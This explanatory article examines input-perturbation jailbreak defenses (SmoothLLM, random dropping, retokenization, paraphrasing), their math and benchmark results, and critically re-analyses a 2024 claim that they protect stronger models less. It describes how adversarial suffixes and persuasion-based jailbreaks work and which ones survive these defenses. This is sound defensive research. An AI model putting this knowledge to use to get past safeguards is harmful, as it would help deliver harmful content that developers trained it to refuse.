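# Why input perturbation defenses lose effectiveness against more capable language models

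## What are input perturbation defenses?

Input perturbation defenses are methods for protecting a language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. These defenses leave the model itself unchanged and alter each prompt before the model answers, by deleting words, changing characters, splitting the text into unusual pieces or having a second model restate it. The change is meant to break an attack while keeping an honest request readable. Researchers published the best-known versions in September and October 2023. A few months later, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported that these defenses did less for GPT-4, the most capable of the three models tested, than for weaker models.

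The approach remains popular, largely because it is easy to install. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a newer defense of the same family, points out that an operator can put a wrapper in front of a running model without retraining it or having access to its parameters. Some people run open models on their own hardware, without a company's moderation. If they have a jailbreak defense, it is usually a wrapper on the input side, according to Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

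### Refusals and jailbreaks

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes refusal training, the method OpenAI traditionally used to make its models safe. The model learns which prompts to answer in full and which to refuse, typically with a line such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Its decision depends on the prompt's apparent intent, so it is sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions" training, which rewards the model for answers that are both safe and useful. The input perturbation defenses of 2023 predate this change, and they work by trying to trigger a refusal.

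Some jailbreaks use an adversarial suffix, a string, usually gibberish, that an automated search has found and that the attacker appends to a harmful request. The request is undisguised, and the suffix gets the model to comply instead of refusing. A meaning-based attack is a fluent prompt that works through what it says, for instance by giving a persuasive reason or setting up a role-play. Zeng and colleagues generated such prompts from a catalog of 40 persuasion techniques drawn from social science, including logical appeals and expert endorsements.

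Pratap and colleagues call such prompts semantic jailbreaks and set two conditions for them, neither of which a gibberish suffix meets. The prompt must read as ordinary language, so that a statistical check for odd text does not flag it, and it must contain no short stretch whose removal would stop it from working.

Researchers score both attacks and defenses by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If an attack works on 80 of 100 requests without a defense and on 30 with one, the defense has lowered the rate by 50 percentage points. A rule or model decides which answers count as harmful, and this judge can be strict or crude. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a jailbreak. For suffix attacks, *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used a much simpler judge, which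 counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it contained none of the phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

### How the defenses work

An honest request might be "Write a short poem about studying in the rain." Before the model processes it, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The model works on these tokens rather than on letters. Common words usually get one token each, while rare words are split into several. If every word in this request is one token and so is the full stop, the request has ten tokens.

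**Random dropping** deletes tokens. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the model first answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal and the procedure ends. Otherwise, the wrapper holds the answer back and makes 20 copies of the prompt, each with a different random 30% of the tokens missing. The poem request has ten tokens, so each copy loses three. One copy might read "Write short about studying in rain." and another "a short poem about studying rain."

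The model generates only ten tokens in reply to each copy, because refusals tend to show in the opening words. The wrapper searches these openings for stock refusal phrases. If more than a fifth of the copies are refused, the wrapper rejects the prompt. Otherwise, the user receives the answer to the original prompt.

This takes up to 21 model calls, 20 of them very short, and the wrapper stops early once the remaining copies cannot change the outcome. On attack prompts sent to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the checks added about 4 seconds to answers that took 21 seconds on average. The allowance of one fifth exists because dropping text can ruin a harmless question. In an example from Cao and colleagues, "Do you like apples?" may become "Do you apples?" A model may well reply that it cannot answer, which looks like a refusal.

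**SmoothLLM**, the defense of Robey and colleagues, changes characters instead of tokens. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the wrapper has no information about whether a suffix is present or where it starts. The poem request has 46 characters, so at a setting of 10% the wrapper makes four random changes (it rounds down). It can make them in three ways:

- *Insert* adds a random character after each of four randomly chosen ones: "Writ7e a shorqt poem aboutZ studying in the r4ain."
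- *Swap* replaces four randomly chosen characters with random ones: "Wr7te a short p=em about stuKying in the ra%n."
- *Patch* overwrites an unbroken run of four: "Write a short poem about s9!Xking in the rain."

The wrapper uses one of these methods to produce N altered copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and the model answers every copy. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the wrapper returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority group. This requires N model calls plus the judge's work, and the user gets an answer to a garbled version of the request. Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that can return the answer to the unaltered prompt, to spare honest users the loss in quality.

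The protection comes from the model, which has to refuse most of the damaged copies of an attack. If most of the copies still produce harmful answers, the majority vote selects a harmful answer. The phrase-list judge would label a harmless poem a "jailbreak" because it contains no refusal, but a user who asked for a poem would still get one, since the poems would win the vote.

**Retokenization** changes where the tokenizer splits the text without changing any characters. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues took the technique from machine translation in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita had introduced it there for a different purpose in *BPE-Dropout* (2019).

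A common type of tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighboring pair ranked highest on a learned priority list, until no listed pair remains. It joins the nine letters of "unrelated" into a single token this way. Provilkov and colleagues made the tokenizer skip each possible merge with a fixed probability at every step, so the same word might come out as "un", "relat" and "ed". The splits are normal when that probability is zero, and the text stays in single characters when it is one. They usually set it to 0.1 while training a translation model, to accustom the model to varied splits, and gave the finished model normally split text.

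Jain and colleagues instead applied the skipping to the prompts of chat models that were already trained, with probabilities from 20% to 80%. With dots marking the extra cuts, the poem request might become "Wr·ite a sh·ort poem ab·out study·ing in the r·ain." A person reading the prompt would see no difference, but the model receives a different and longer sequence of tokens. The defense needs only one model call, and the user gets the answer from that call.

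**Paraphrasing** rewords the whole prompt. Jain and colleagues sent each prompt to GPT-3.5 with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" and capped the result at 100 tokens. The poem request might come back as "Compose a brief poem on studying while it rains." The protected model receives only the paraphrase, and its answer is final, so the defense takes two calls, one to each model.

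Using a second model to paraphrase prompts has side effects. GPT-3.5 sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful prompt, so an attacker also had to get past its refusals. In rare cases it answered an honest request instead of paraphrasing it. The wrapper then passed that answer to Vicuna as the prompt, and Vicuna thanked the user for the information.

### Two uses of an altered prompt

Zeng and colleagues sort these methods by the purpose of the alteration. They call paraphrasing and retokenization "mutation-based" because the model answers the altered prompt. They call random dropping and SmoothLLM "detection-based" because the wrapper checks how altering the prompt changes the responses, and treats the change as evidence of an attack.

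The two uses have different drawbacks. A mutation-based defense takes little compute, but every honest user gets an answer to a slightly altered version of their prompt. Random dropping leaves accepted answers unchanged but requires extra model calls. SmoothLLM has both drawbacks, because it compares several responses, as a detector does, and in its standard form also returns an answer to damaged text. The newer defense in *AlcaTRAz* tries to avoid this with a single learned rewrite of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to answer many random copies.

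The defenses also differ in how many refusals they need to stop an attack. Paraphrasing and retokenization need only one refusal of the altered prompt. Random dropping needs refusals for more than a fifth of the altered copies, and SmoothLLM needs most of its copies to fail as jailbreaks. All of these defenses rely on the model's own refusal training, and the alteration is only meant to remove whatever was suppressing the refusal.

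### The shared assumption

All four methods rely on the alteration disrupting an attack while leaving an honest request understandable. Ordinary language is redundant, so a reader who sees "p=em" next to "short" can guess the word. An adversarial suffix lacks this redundancy if its effect depends on an exact string. Robey and colleagues use k for a suffix's instability threshold, the number of changed characters at which it stops working, and derive a mathematical guarantee from it.

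Jain and colleagues stated the assumption most plainly for paraphrasing. Ideally, the paraphrasing model preserves a natural instruction but cannot reproduce an adversarial string accurately enough for the attack to work. They similarly hypothesized that attacks exploit particular combinations of tokens, which retokenization would break up by splitting the text in unusual ways. They argued that models should still handle ordinary text split this way, because training data is full of misspellings and other oddities that produce broken tokens.

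The first half of the assumption fails if the damage is too heavy. In one test, Robey and colleagues swapped 20% of the characters in a prompt for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. This reply was useless even to an attacker, but it contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so the judge recorded a successful jailbreak. Robey and colleagues call the point at which a prompt loses its meaning the incoherency threshold, and advise staying well below it.

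The defender must damage the prompt enough to break the attack but still leave the request legible, and what is legible depends on the model. When Cao and colleagues tested random dropping on honest questions, GPT-3.5 answered 99.3% of them both with and without the defense. They attributed this to the "strong semantics comprehension abilities" of larger models. This helps the defender with honest requests, which are more likely to stay legible to such a model after the damage.

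A more capable model is probably better at working out the intended request from a damaged or reworded prompt. Capability here means general performance on language tasks, not parameter count or safety training. It is less clear how this ability affects whether perturbation disrupts attacks. A gibberish suffix gives the model little to recover, but a persuasive argument works through its meaning, and a model that can reconstruct a garbled request for a poem can presumably reconstruct a garbled argument too.

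## Why did these defenses work at first?

In the autumn of 2023, input perturbation defenses mostly had to stop adversarial suffixes from GCG, an automated search that Andy Zou and colleagues had published that July. GCG tunes a string against one or more chosen models until they stop refusing. Robey and colleagues counted about 256,000 model queries per suffix at the default settings, which took about 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. The search keeps whatever string works exactly as written, with no preference for strings that would still work with a typo. The early defenses exploited this, and most of them worked well against these suffixes.

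### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Jain and colleagues tuned 20-token suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, another small open chat model. Without a defense, the attack success rate was 79% on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt first, the rates fell to 5% and 33%. Most paraphrases restated the harmful request in clean prose and left out the gibberish. Paraphrasing never turned a failed attack on Vicuna into a successful one.

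Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on both models. The attack still succeeded 33% of the time on Guanaco, but Guanaco answered 31% of the same harmful requests with no suffix attached. Vicuna answered 5% of them without a suffix. An attacker could therefore have gotten most of the remaining successes by asking directly.

A third model, Alpaca-7B, rarely refused harmful requests even without an attack, so a defense had almost no refusals to restore. It answered 95% of the plain harmful requests, 96% with a suffix and 88% after paraphrasing. The small drop after paraphrasing came from GPT-3.5's own refusals.

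Paraphrasing reduced performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. An attacker could also defeat it in principle. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce an adversarial string exactly. Their method required access to the paraphraser's parameters, which an attacker would not normally have.

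Retokenization did less. Of the settings that Jain and colleagues tried, skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. They added Falcon-7B, a model with a different vocabulary, on which they had not tuned the suffixes. The attack success rates at the 40% setting were:

| Model | Suffix, normal splits | Suffix, 40% skipped | No suffix, normal splits | No suffix, 40% skipped |
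|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

On Vicuna, the suffix still raised the attack success rate by 41 percentage points after retokenization, so breaking up the tokens disrupted only some of the attacks. On Falcon, the suffix gave the attacker no advantage even without the defense, so there was no effect for retokenization to remove.

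The last two columns suggest a side effect. Splitting a plain harmful request in unusual ways made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer it, and at higher settings Guanaco complied about as often without the suffix as with it. Jain and colleagues checked by hand that the answers were coherent. They concluded that models trained to refuse normally split requests are worse at refusing oddly split ones, and suggested adding random splits to training.

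Some of the protection they measured may also have come from the model failing to understand prompts rather than refusing them. They identified refusals using a list of phrases, like the one used for SmoothLLM. With 80% of merges skipped, Vicuna answered one attack prompt by apologizing and asking what the user meant. Their method counts this as a refusal, although the model had evidently failed to understand the prompt.

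### SmoothLLM against suffixes

Robey and colleagues first changed between 5% and 20% of the characters in the suffix, leaving the request intact. At nearly every setting, the attack success rate fell by at least half. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-13B and about 51% of requests to Llama 2. The full defense, with swap changes and more than six copies, reduced both rates to below 1%.

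Even two copies sharply reduced the attack success rate. A tie counts in the defender's favor, so the attack has to succeed on both copies. At a setting of 10%, two copies with swap changes lowered the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Patch changes were less effective, with rates of 39.8% and 11.0%.

Robey and colleagues also attacked their own defense, using GCG to tune suffixes against a stand-in for SmoothLLM that GCG could work with. These suffixes did no better against the real defense than ordinary ones.

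Robey and colleagues could not run GCG directly on closed models, so they reused suffixes it had found on Vicuna. These succeeded on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 24.9% to Google's PaLM 2, but on only 5.6% to GPT-4 and under 2% to two versions of Claude. SmoothLLM, at its best settings, reduced all of these rates to below 1%. Zou and colleagues had originally reported 34.5% for GPT-4, and Robey and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had since patched the model. SmoothLLM could lower GPT-4's rate by at most 5.6 percentage points because so few of the suffixes worked on it. A small reduction on a strong model therefore does not by itself show that the defense failed.

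### The guarantee behind the vote

SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that the suffix is what Robey and colleagues call *k*-unstable for a given model, meaning that the jailbreak fails if *k* or more of the suffix's characters are changed and succeeds if fewer are. Under this assumption, one can calculate how likely a single damaged copy is to break the attack, and from that, how likely the vote is to block it.

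The prompts that Robey and colleagues generated for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, of which the suffix made up 95 and the request the other 73. At a setting of 10%, SmoothLLM swaps 16 characters (16.8, rounded down). The suffix takes up 57% of the prompt, so about 9 of the 16 changes should land in it. The chance that exactly *i* of them do is

P(*i*) = C(95, *i*) × C(73, 16 − *i*) / C(168, 16),

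where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The numerator counts the ways to place *i* changes in the suffix and the rest in the request, and the denominator counts all the ways to place 16 changes in the prompt. (The formula that Robey and colleagues print has C(16, *i*) as its first term. That must be a slip, since the resulting probabilities do not add up to 1.)

If *k* is 5, the attack breaks when at least 5 changes fall in the suffix. The chance of this is the sum of P(5) through P(16), or 99.2%. SmoothLLM draws each replacement from 100 characters, so one time in a hundred it puts back the original character. Allowing for this lowers the chance that the attack breaks, α, to 99.1%.

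The vote blocks the attack if at least half of the *N* copies break it. The copies are independent, like flips of a biased coin, so the chance of a successful defense is

the sum, for *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, of C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*).

For the same prompt and ten copies, the two formulas give these results for different values of *k*:

| *k* | One copy breaks the attack (α) | The vote blocks the attack |
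|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% |

Voting amplifies whatever a single copy tends to do. At *k* = 8, it turns a decent chance of blocking the attack into near certainty, but at *k* = 10 it leaves the defender worse off than with one copy. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) derived a condition of this kind for any defense that votes over altered copies, without assuming a sharp threshold. An α of 89% with ten copies, or 77% with twenty, is enough to block an attack at least 95% of the time. This bound is cautious, as the row for *k* = 8 shows. The required α falls as the number of copies grows, but never below one half.

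Patches are also weaker in theory, which fits their poorer results in the experiments. A 16-character patch can start at 153 places in the example prompt, and at 58 of these it misses the suffix completely. With *k* = 5, a patch breaks the attack only about 60% of the time, and ten copies block it about 82% of the time.

The guarantee stops applying at the row for *k* = 17. SmoothLLM makes only 16 changes at this setting, which is never enough, and Robey and colleagues state their result only for values of *k* within the permitted number of changes. A defender can permit more changes, but only until the request becomes illegible. If an attack still works after any number of changes that leaves the request legible, it has no usable *k* and the guarantee doesn't cover it. A persuasive argument in ordinary language may well be such an attack. SmoothLLM did reduce the success of some meaning-based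 attacks in Robey and colleagues' tests, but the formula gives no reason to expect this.

Even for suffixes, the proof treats damage to the request as if it made no difference. The definition of *k* covers only changes to the suffix, with the request intact. But about 7 of the 16 changes land in the request. Breaking the suffix achieves little unless the model still recognizes the request as harmful, with 7 of its 73 characters replaced, and refuses it.

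### Replacing the sharp threshold

Real suffixes do not fail all at once at a fixed number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, a paper from November of that year, measured how success falls as the damage grows. They used 500 harmful prompts and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and damaged the suffixes with swaps and with patches. The first few changes did most of the work, after which the curve flattened out above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swap changes, they fitted

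success rate after *k* changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

One explanation is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If every change has the same chance of hitting one, the share of attacks still working shrinks by a constant factor with each change. Here the factor is about 0.69, so each change disables almost a third of the attacks that can still be disabled. The last term means that 1.3% of attacks keep working however many characters are changed, so the original assumption is, strictly speaking, false for these attacks.

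Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace Robey and colleagues' assumption with a weaker one. They call a suffix (*k*, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed. Setting ε to zero gives Robey and colleagues' guarantee. Otherwise, the chance that the attack fails on one perturbed copy is at least (1 − ε) times the chance that *k* or more changes reach the suffix. This is a lower bound because it leaves out attacks that fail after fewer than *k* changes.

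A defender decides how much risk to accept, then uses the measured curve to choose *k*. If a 5% risk is acceptable, the curve for Llama 2 gives *k* = 6. In the 168-character example, one perturbed copy then breaks the attack at least 92% of the time, and a vote over ten copies blocks it more than 99.9% of the time. So for this attack and model, giving up the sharp threshold barely weakens the defense.

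The curve for patches falls more slowly and levels off at 4.3%, so getting down to 5% would take 28 changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example prompt has 240 characters, so a 10% setting allows only 24 changes. They use a looser target for patches, with *k* = 10 and a 10% risk.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate is more realistic than the original but narrower, because it depends on measurements. It holds only for an attacker who does not adapt to the defense, and only for the model and attack used to fit the curve. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and tell practitioners to refit the curve for each new setting. Attack suffixes generally failed faster on Vicuna than on Llama 2, and the success rate of meaning-based prompts fell more slowly and levelled off higher than that of suffixes.

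### The threshold depends on the model

Robey and colleagues originally defined instability "with respect to that LLM" because the threshold *k* describes how one model responds to damaged versions of a string. The same suffix can have one threshold on Vicuna, another on Llama 2, and none on a model that it does not jailbreak. Robey and colleagues found that suffixes tuned on Vicuna did not work on Llama 2, or the other way around. A calculation that uses *k* = 5 for one model therefore guarantees nothing about another, even if the prompt, the number of copies and the share of changed characters stay the same.

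More recent tests suggest that SmoothLLM's effectiveness can vary widely between models. Lin and colleagues tested it against GCG suffixes on three open models of about the same size. It lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.6% on Vicuna and from 49.4% to 0.8% on Llama 2, much as in 2023. On Qwen2.5, a newer model from Alibaba, the rate fell only from 19.4% to 12.0%. Qwen2.5 was also the best of the three at following instructions, scoring 61.6% on a standard benchmark, compared with 38.1% for Vicuna and 36.6% for Llama 2.

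Qwen2.5 evidently refuses most of these requests when it receives them in readable form. Lin and colleagues' own defense rewords the damaged copies into normal text before the model answers them, and its best version left a success rate of only 1.0%. This makes it unlikely that the remaining 12% under SmoothLLM were mostly requests that Qwen2.5 would answer anyway, as with Guanaco. Either the suffixes survived the damage more often than on the older models, or Qwen2.5 was worse at refusing garbled requests.

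This is only one model, though, and another newer one behaved quite differently. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested SmoothLLM on Llama 3 8B, the successor to the Llama 2 model in the early experiments. GCG succeeded on 84.2% of requests without a defense and 3.5% with SmoothLLM. The paper used different prompts and a trained classifier as the main judge, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, but the drop shows that suffixes can remain fragile on a newer model.

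## Where does the claim about stronger models come from, and do its numbers support it?

The claim that perturbation defenses do less for stronger models comes from a single table in a January 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues. Most of the paper is about using persuasion to attack language models, but near the end they tested existing defenses against their own persuasive prompts. They observed that "the more advanced the models are, the less effective current defenses are."

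The sentence overstates what the table shows. Paraphrasing and retokenization did protect Llama 2, the weakest of the three models, far more than the other two, but random dropping and the three kinds of random character changes show no such pattern. Most of the evidence that GPT-4 is harder to protect than GPT-3.5 comes from seven requests under one defense.

### The experiment

The test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, after other researchers had removed the duplicates. For each request, Zeng and colleagues sent the model a persuasive rewording based on each of their 40 techniques in turn, stopping when an answer got the top harm score. They ran up to ten trials per request, each a full pass through the techniques, so a model could face 400 attempts at the same request, and the attack counted as successful if any one of them got the top score.

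By this measure, persuasion worked on 46 of the 50 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 47 for GPT-3.5 and 46 for GPT-4. These nearly equal starting points are a strength of the design because they gave a defense as much room to reduce the attack's success on GPT-4 as on Llama 2. The early suffix tests on GPT-4 left less room for a defense to show an effect.

The attack tests also included Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. No persuasive prompt succeeded against either model in three trials, so Zeng and colleagues left both out of the defense tests. The sentence about "advanced" models is therefore based on two other models, both from one company.

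GPT-4 judged the answers using a rubric and the developer's usage policy. Earlier work had found that its scores agreed well with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.792, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). With up to 400 attempts per request, even rare scoring errors could inflate the success rate. But across three trials, none of the 6,000 prompts sent to each Claude model produced an answer that scored a 5, so the judge evidently does not give top scores to refusals.

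### The defense settings

Zeng and colleagues mostly copied the settings of the original papers. They used ChatGPT for paraphrasing and kept the default settings for random dropping. For SmoothLLM, they tested insert, swap and patch changes separately, each at a setting of 20% with ten copies, and used a list of phrases to detect refusals.

Jain and colleagues retokenized prompts by skipping merges inside the tokenizer. Retokenization needed a workaround for OpenAI's models because users can send them only text, which OpenAI's own software then splits into tokens. The appendix says only that the method follows Jain and colleagues, but a printed example for GPT-4 shows that spaces were put inside words. The request for a poem about studying in the rain might become "Wr ite a sh ort po em ab out stu dying in the r ain."

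This differs from the original defense, which changed no characters. The paper does not specify whether Llama 2's prompts got the same treatment. Llama 2 is an open model, so its tokenizer can skip merges as Jain and colleagues intended. If Llama 2 was tested with the original method and the GPT models with added spaces, the retokenization results compare two different treatments.

### The results

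The table below gives the attack success rate for each model, with the change in percentage points in brackets. It includes RAIN, which has a model rate an answer as harmful or harmless. RAIN is not a perturbation defense, because it does not change the prompt.

| Defense | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | 34% (−58) | 58% (−36) | 60% (−32) |
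| Retokenization | 24% (−68) | 62% (−32) | 76% (−16) |
| Random dropping | 82% (−10) | 84% (−10) | 80% (−12) |
| SmoothLLM, insert | 92% (0) | 88% (−6) | 86% (−6) |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 92% (0) | 76% (−18) | 80% (−12) |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 92% (0) | 86% (−8) | 84% (−8) |
| RAIN | 60% (−32) | 70% (−24) | 88% (−4) |

The results for paraphrasing and retokenization fit the claim, at least when GPT-4 is compared with Llama 2. Paraphrasing blocked 29 of the 46 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 16 of the 46 on GPT-4. Retokenization blocked 34 on Llama 2 and 8 on GPT-4.

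Random dropping shows no trend. It blocked five attacks on Llama 2, five on GPT-3.5 and six on GPT-4. This is weak evidence against the claim, because a defense that barely works on any model can't do much worse on a strong one.

The results for SmoothLLM show the opposite pattern. It protected the GPT models a little and Llama 2 not at all, whichever way it altered the prompts. Persuasive prompts have no fragile suffix to break, so a poor result is expected, but a change of exactly zero in all three rows is odd. It may be an artifact of the phrase list. In Robey and colleagues' own test at 20%, the list had counted a confused reply from Llama 2 as a jailbreak. If most of the ten copies drew similar replies, the vote would have let every attack through. Llama 2 would then have gone unprotected because it was too easily confused, which is nearly the opposite of the claim.

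The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is even less one-sided. GPT-4 had a higher attack success rate than GPT-3.5 under paraphrasing, retokenization and swap changes, and a lower one under random dropping, insert changes and patches. Only the retokenization gap is larger than two requests. Yet Zeng and colleagues write in the table's caption, without qualification, that the defenses are less effective on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

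### How much could be chance?

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2%, as expected from a single run over 50 requests. Zeng and colleagues give no error bars. Jain and colleagues averaged four runs for retokenization because the splits are random.

The usual textbook error bar is too narrow for a test this small. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* requests, its two ends are

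(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The terms in *z*² pull the estimate toward one half and keep the interval between 0 and 100%, which matters most when *n* is small or *p* is extreme.

For retokenization, this gives about 48% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and 63% to 86% for GPT-4. These ranges overlap, so the data are compatible with the two models having the same true rate. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so it is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself. Combining the Wilson intervals for each pair of models gives these gaps, in percentage points:

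| Gap in attack success rate | Paraphrasing | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 minus Llama 2 | 24 (4 to 41) | 38 (19 to 54) |
| GPT-4 minus Llama 2 | 26 (6 to 43) | 52 (33 to 66) |
| GPT-4 minus GPT-3.5 | 2 (−17 to 21) | 14 (−4 to 31) |

The retokenization gaps between Llama 2 and the GPT models are far too large to be due to chance, but the paraphrasing gaps are less certain. Six perturbation defenses and three pairs of models allow 18 comparisons, and about one in twenty intervals would exclude zero by chance even if all the models were alike. Swap changes produce a similarly uncertain gap in the opposite direction, with Llama 2's rate 16 points higher than GPT-3.5's (interval 1 to 30). If the paraphrasing result counts as evidence that weaker models get more protection, the swap result counts as some evidence against it.

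The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is not statistically significant under either defense. Their results differ by one request under paraphrasing and by seven under retokenization. If the true rates under retokenization were 62% and 76%, a test would need about 170 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations treat each model's results as independent, although all three models were tested on the same 50 requests. Bowyer and colleagues treat such paired data as a separate case, in which models should be compared request by request. The published totals don't allow that comparison, but they do limit its possible results. After retokenization, GPT-4 complied with seven more requests than GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 complied with every request that GPT-3.5 did, the split is seven to zero, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only 1.6%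 of the time. If there was one request with which only GPT-3.5 complied, the split is eight to one and the figure rises to 3.9%. At nine to two it is 6.5%, above the conventional 5% limit. The retokenization gap between the GPT models is therefore convincing only if GPT-3.5 complied with at most one request that GPT-4 did not.

### The explanation

Zeng and colleagues were more careful about the cause than about the trend. They wrote that paraphrasing and retokenization defended Llama 2 better "likely because GPT models can better understand altered inputs." They also suggested that the defenses become less useful "possibly because advanced models grasp context better."

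The paper's conclusion adds that advanced models may have an "enhanced understanding of persuasion." This mainly concerns a separate claim in the paper, that stronger models are easier to persuade in the first place. The evidence for that claim is also thin. After three trials, persuasion had worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 88% to GPT-4, a difference of one request, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was ahead by one. Weiyan Shi, one of the paper's authors, was also tentative in a later talk, *Persuade AIs*, saying that better models are "sometimes more vulnerable" to persuasion, "maybe" because they understand it better.

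The idea that stronger models understand altered prompts better is plausible for retokenization. A small model may be unable to follow a long argument when spaces break up its words, while a larger model may still follow it. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, since they did not measure how much of the altered text any model understood. They could have asked each model to restate the altered prompts, or given it harmless questions altered to the same degree.

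Paraphrasing is harder to explain this way because the model receives fluent English, written by ChatGPT, with nothing to decipher. In the printed example, an emotional appeal that began with "I need you to really understand" became "I require you to grasp", and the rest followed the original sentence by sentence. Llama 2 can read prose like that, yet the success rate of attacks against it fell by 58 points. A more capable model might still pick up a persuasive point that the new wording has weakened, but that would require following an argument rather than recovering damaged text.

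The RAIN result also fits the explanation poorly. RAIN produced the table's only gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose interval excludes zero (18 points, with an interval of 2 to 33), but it does not alter the prompt, so a better grasp of altered inputs cannot explain that gap. Something else about GPT-4 or its answers made RAIN less effective, and the same factor could have affected the other rows. GPT-4 is not hard to protect in general, since attacks on it succeeded only 2% of the time under a summarizing defense from the same paper.

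### What the design cannot separate

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make the better comparison because the same company built both, but the evidence for a difference is weakest between them. The strong evidence comes from comparing Llama 2 with the GPT models, which differ in much more than capability because Meta trained Llama 2 and OpenAI trained the GPT models, with different data and different methods for teaching refusal.

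Llama 2 seems to have been the most likely of the three models to refuse. After three trials, persuasion had worked on 68% of requests, well below the rates for the GPT models. A model that refuses readily may need only a small change in the prompt to start refusing again, however well it understands the text. If so, the defenses worked well on Llama 2 mainly because of its safety training rather than its lower capability.

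The prompts also differed between models, because the search stopped at the first success and Zeng and colleagues tested the defenses on the prompts it found for each model. Some of these prompts were probably much more fragile than others. Going from three trials to ten added 12 successes on Llama 2, four on GPT-3.5 and two on GPT-4. A prompt found only after more than a hundred failures may barely work, so almost any rewording would make it fail.

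If the defenses blocked every one of these late successes, 17 of Llama 2's 34 early successes (50%) would have survived paraphrasing, compared with 30 of GPT-4's 44 (68%). The gap would be 18 points, down from 28 when the late successes are included. For retokenization, the survival rates would be 35% and 86%, still a gap of 51 points. Fragile prompts could therefore explain a good part of the paraphrasing result but little of the retokenization result, unless Llama 2's early successes were also more fragile than GPT-4's.

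Resending the successful prompts unaltered would have shown how many fail on a second attempt even without the defense. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some prompts will fail the second time anyway, and those failures would be wrongly attributed to the defense. Testing the same prompts on all three models would have removed the differences between the prompt sets, although fewer prompts would have worked on every model.

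Zeng and colleagues scored strictly, counting every score from 1 to 4 as a refusal, including answers that complied but lacked detailed harmful content. If Llama 2 accepted a retokenized request but misread part of it and gave a vague answer, the table would record this as a success for the defense, even though the model had not refused. The vagueness would be a real effect of lower capability, but the defense would have made the answer worse without restoring the refusal.

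*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that error bars cannot repair problems of this kind. Two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities accurately. The paper's example of a bad comparison is an imagined medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

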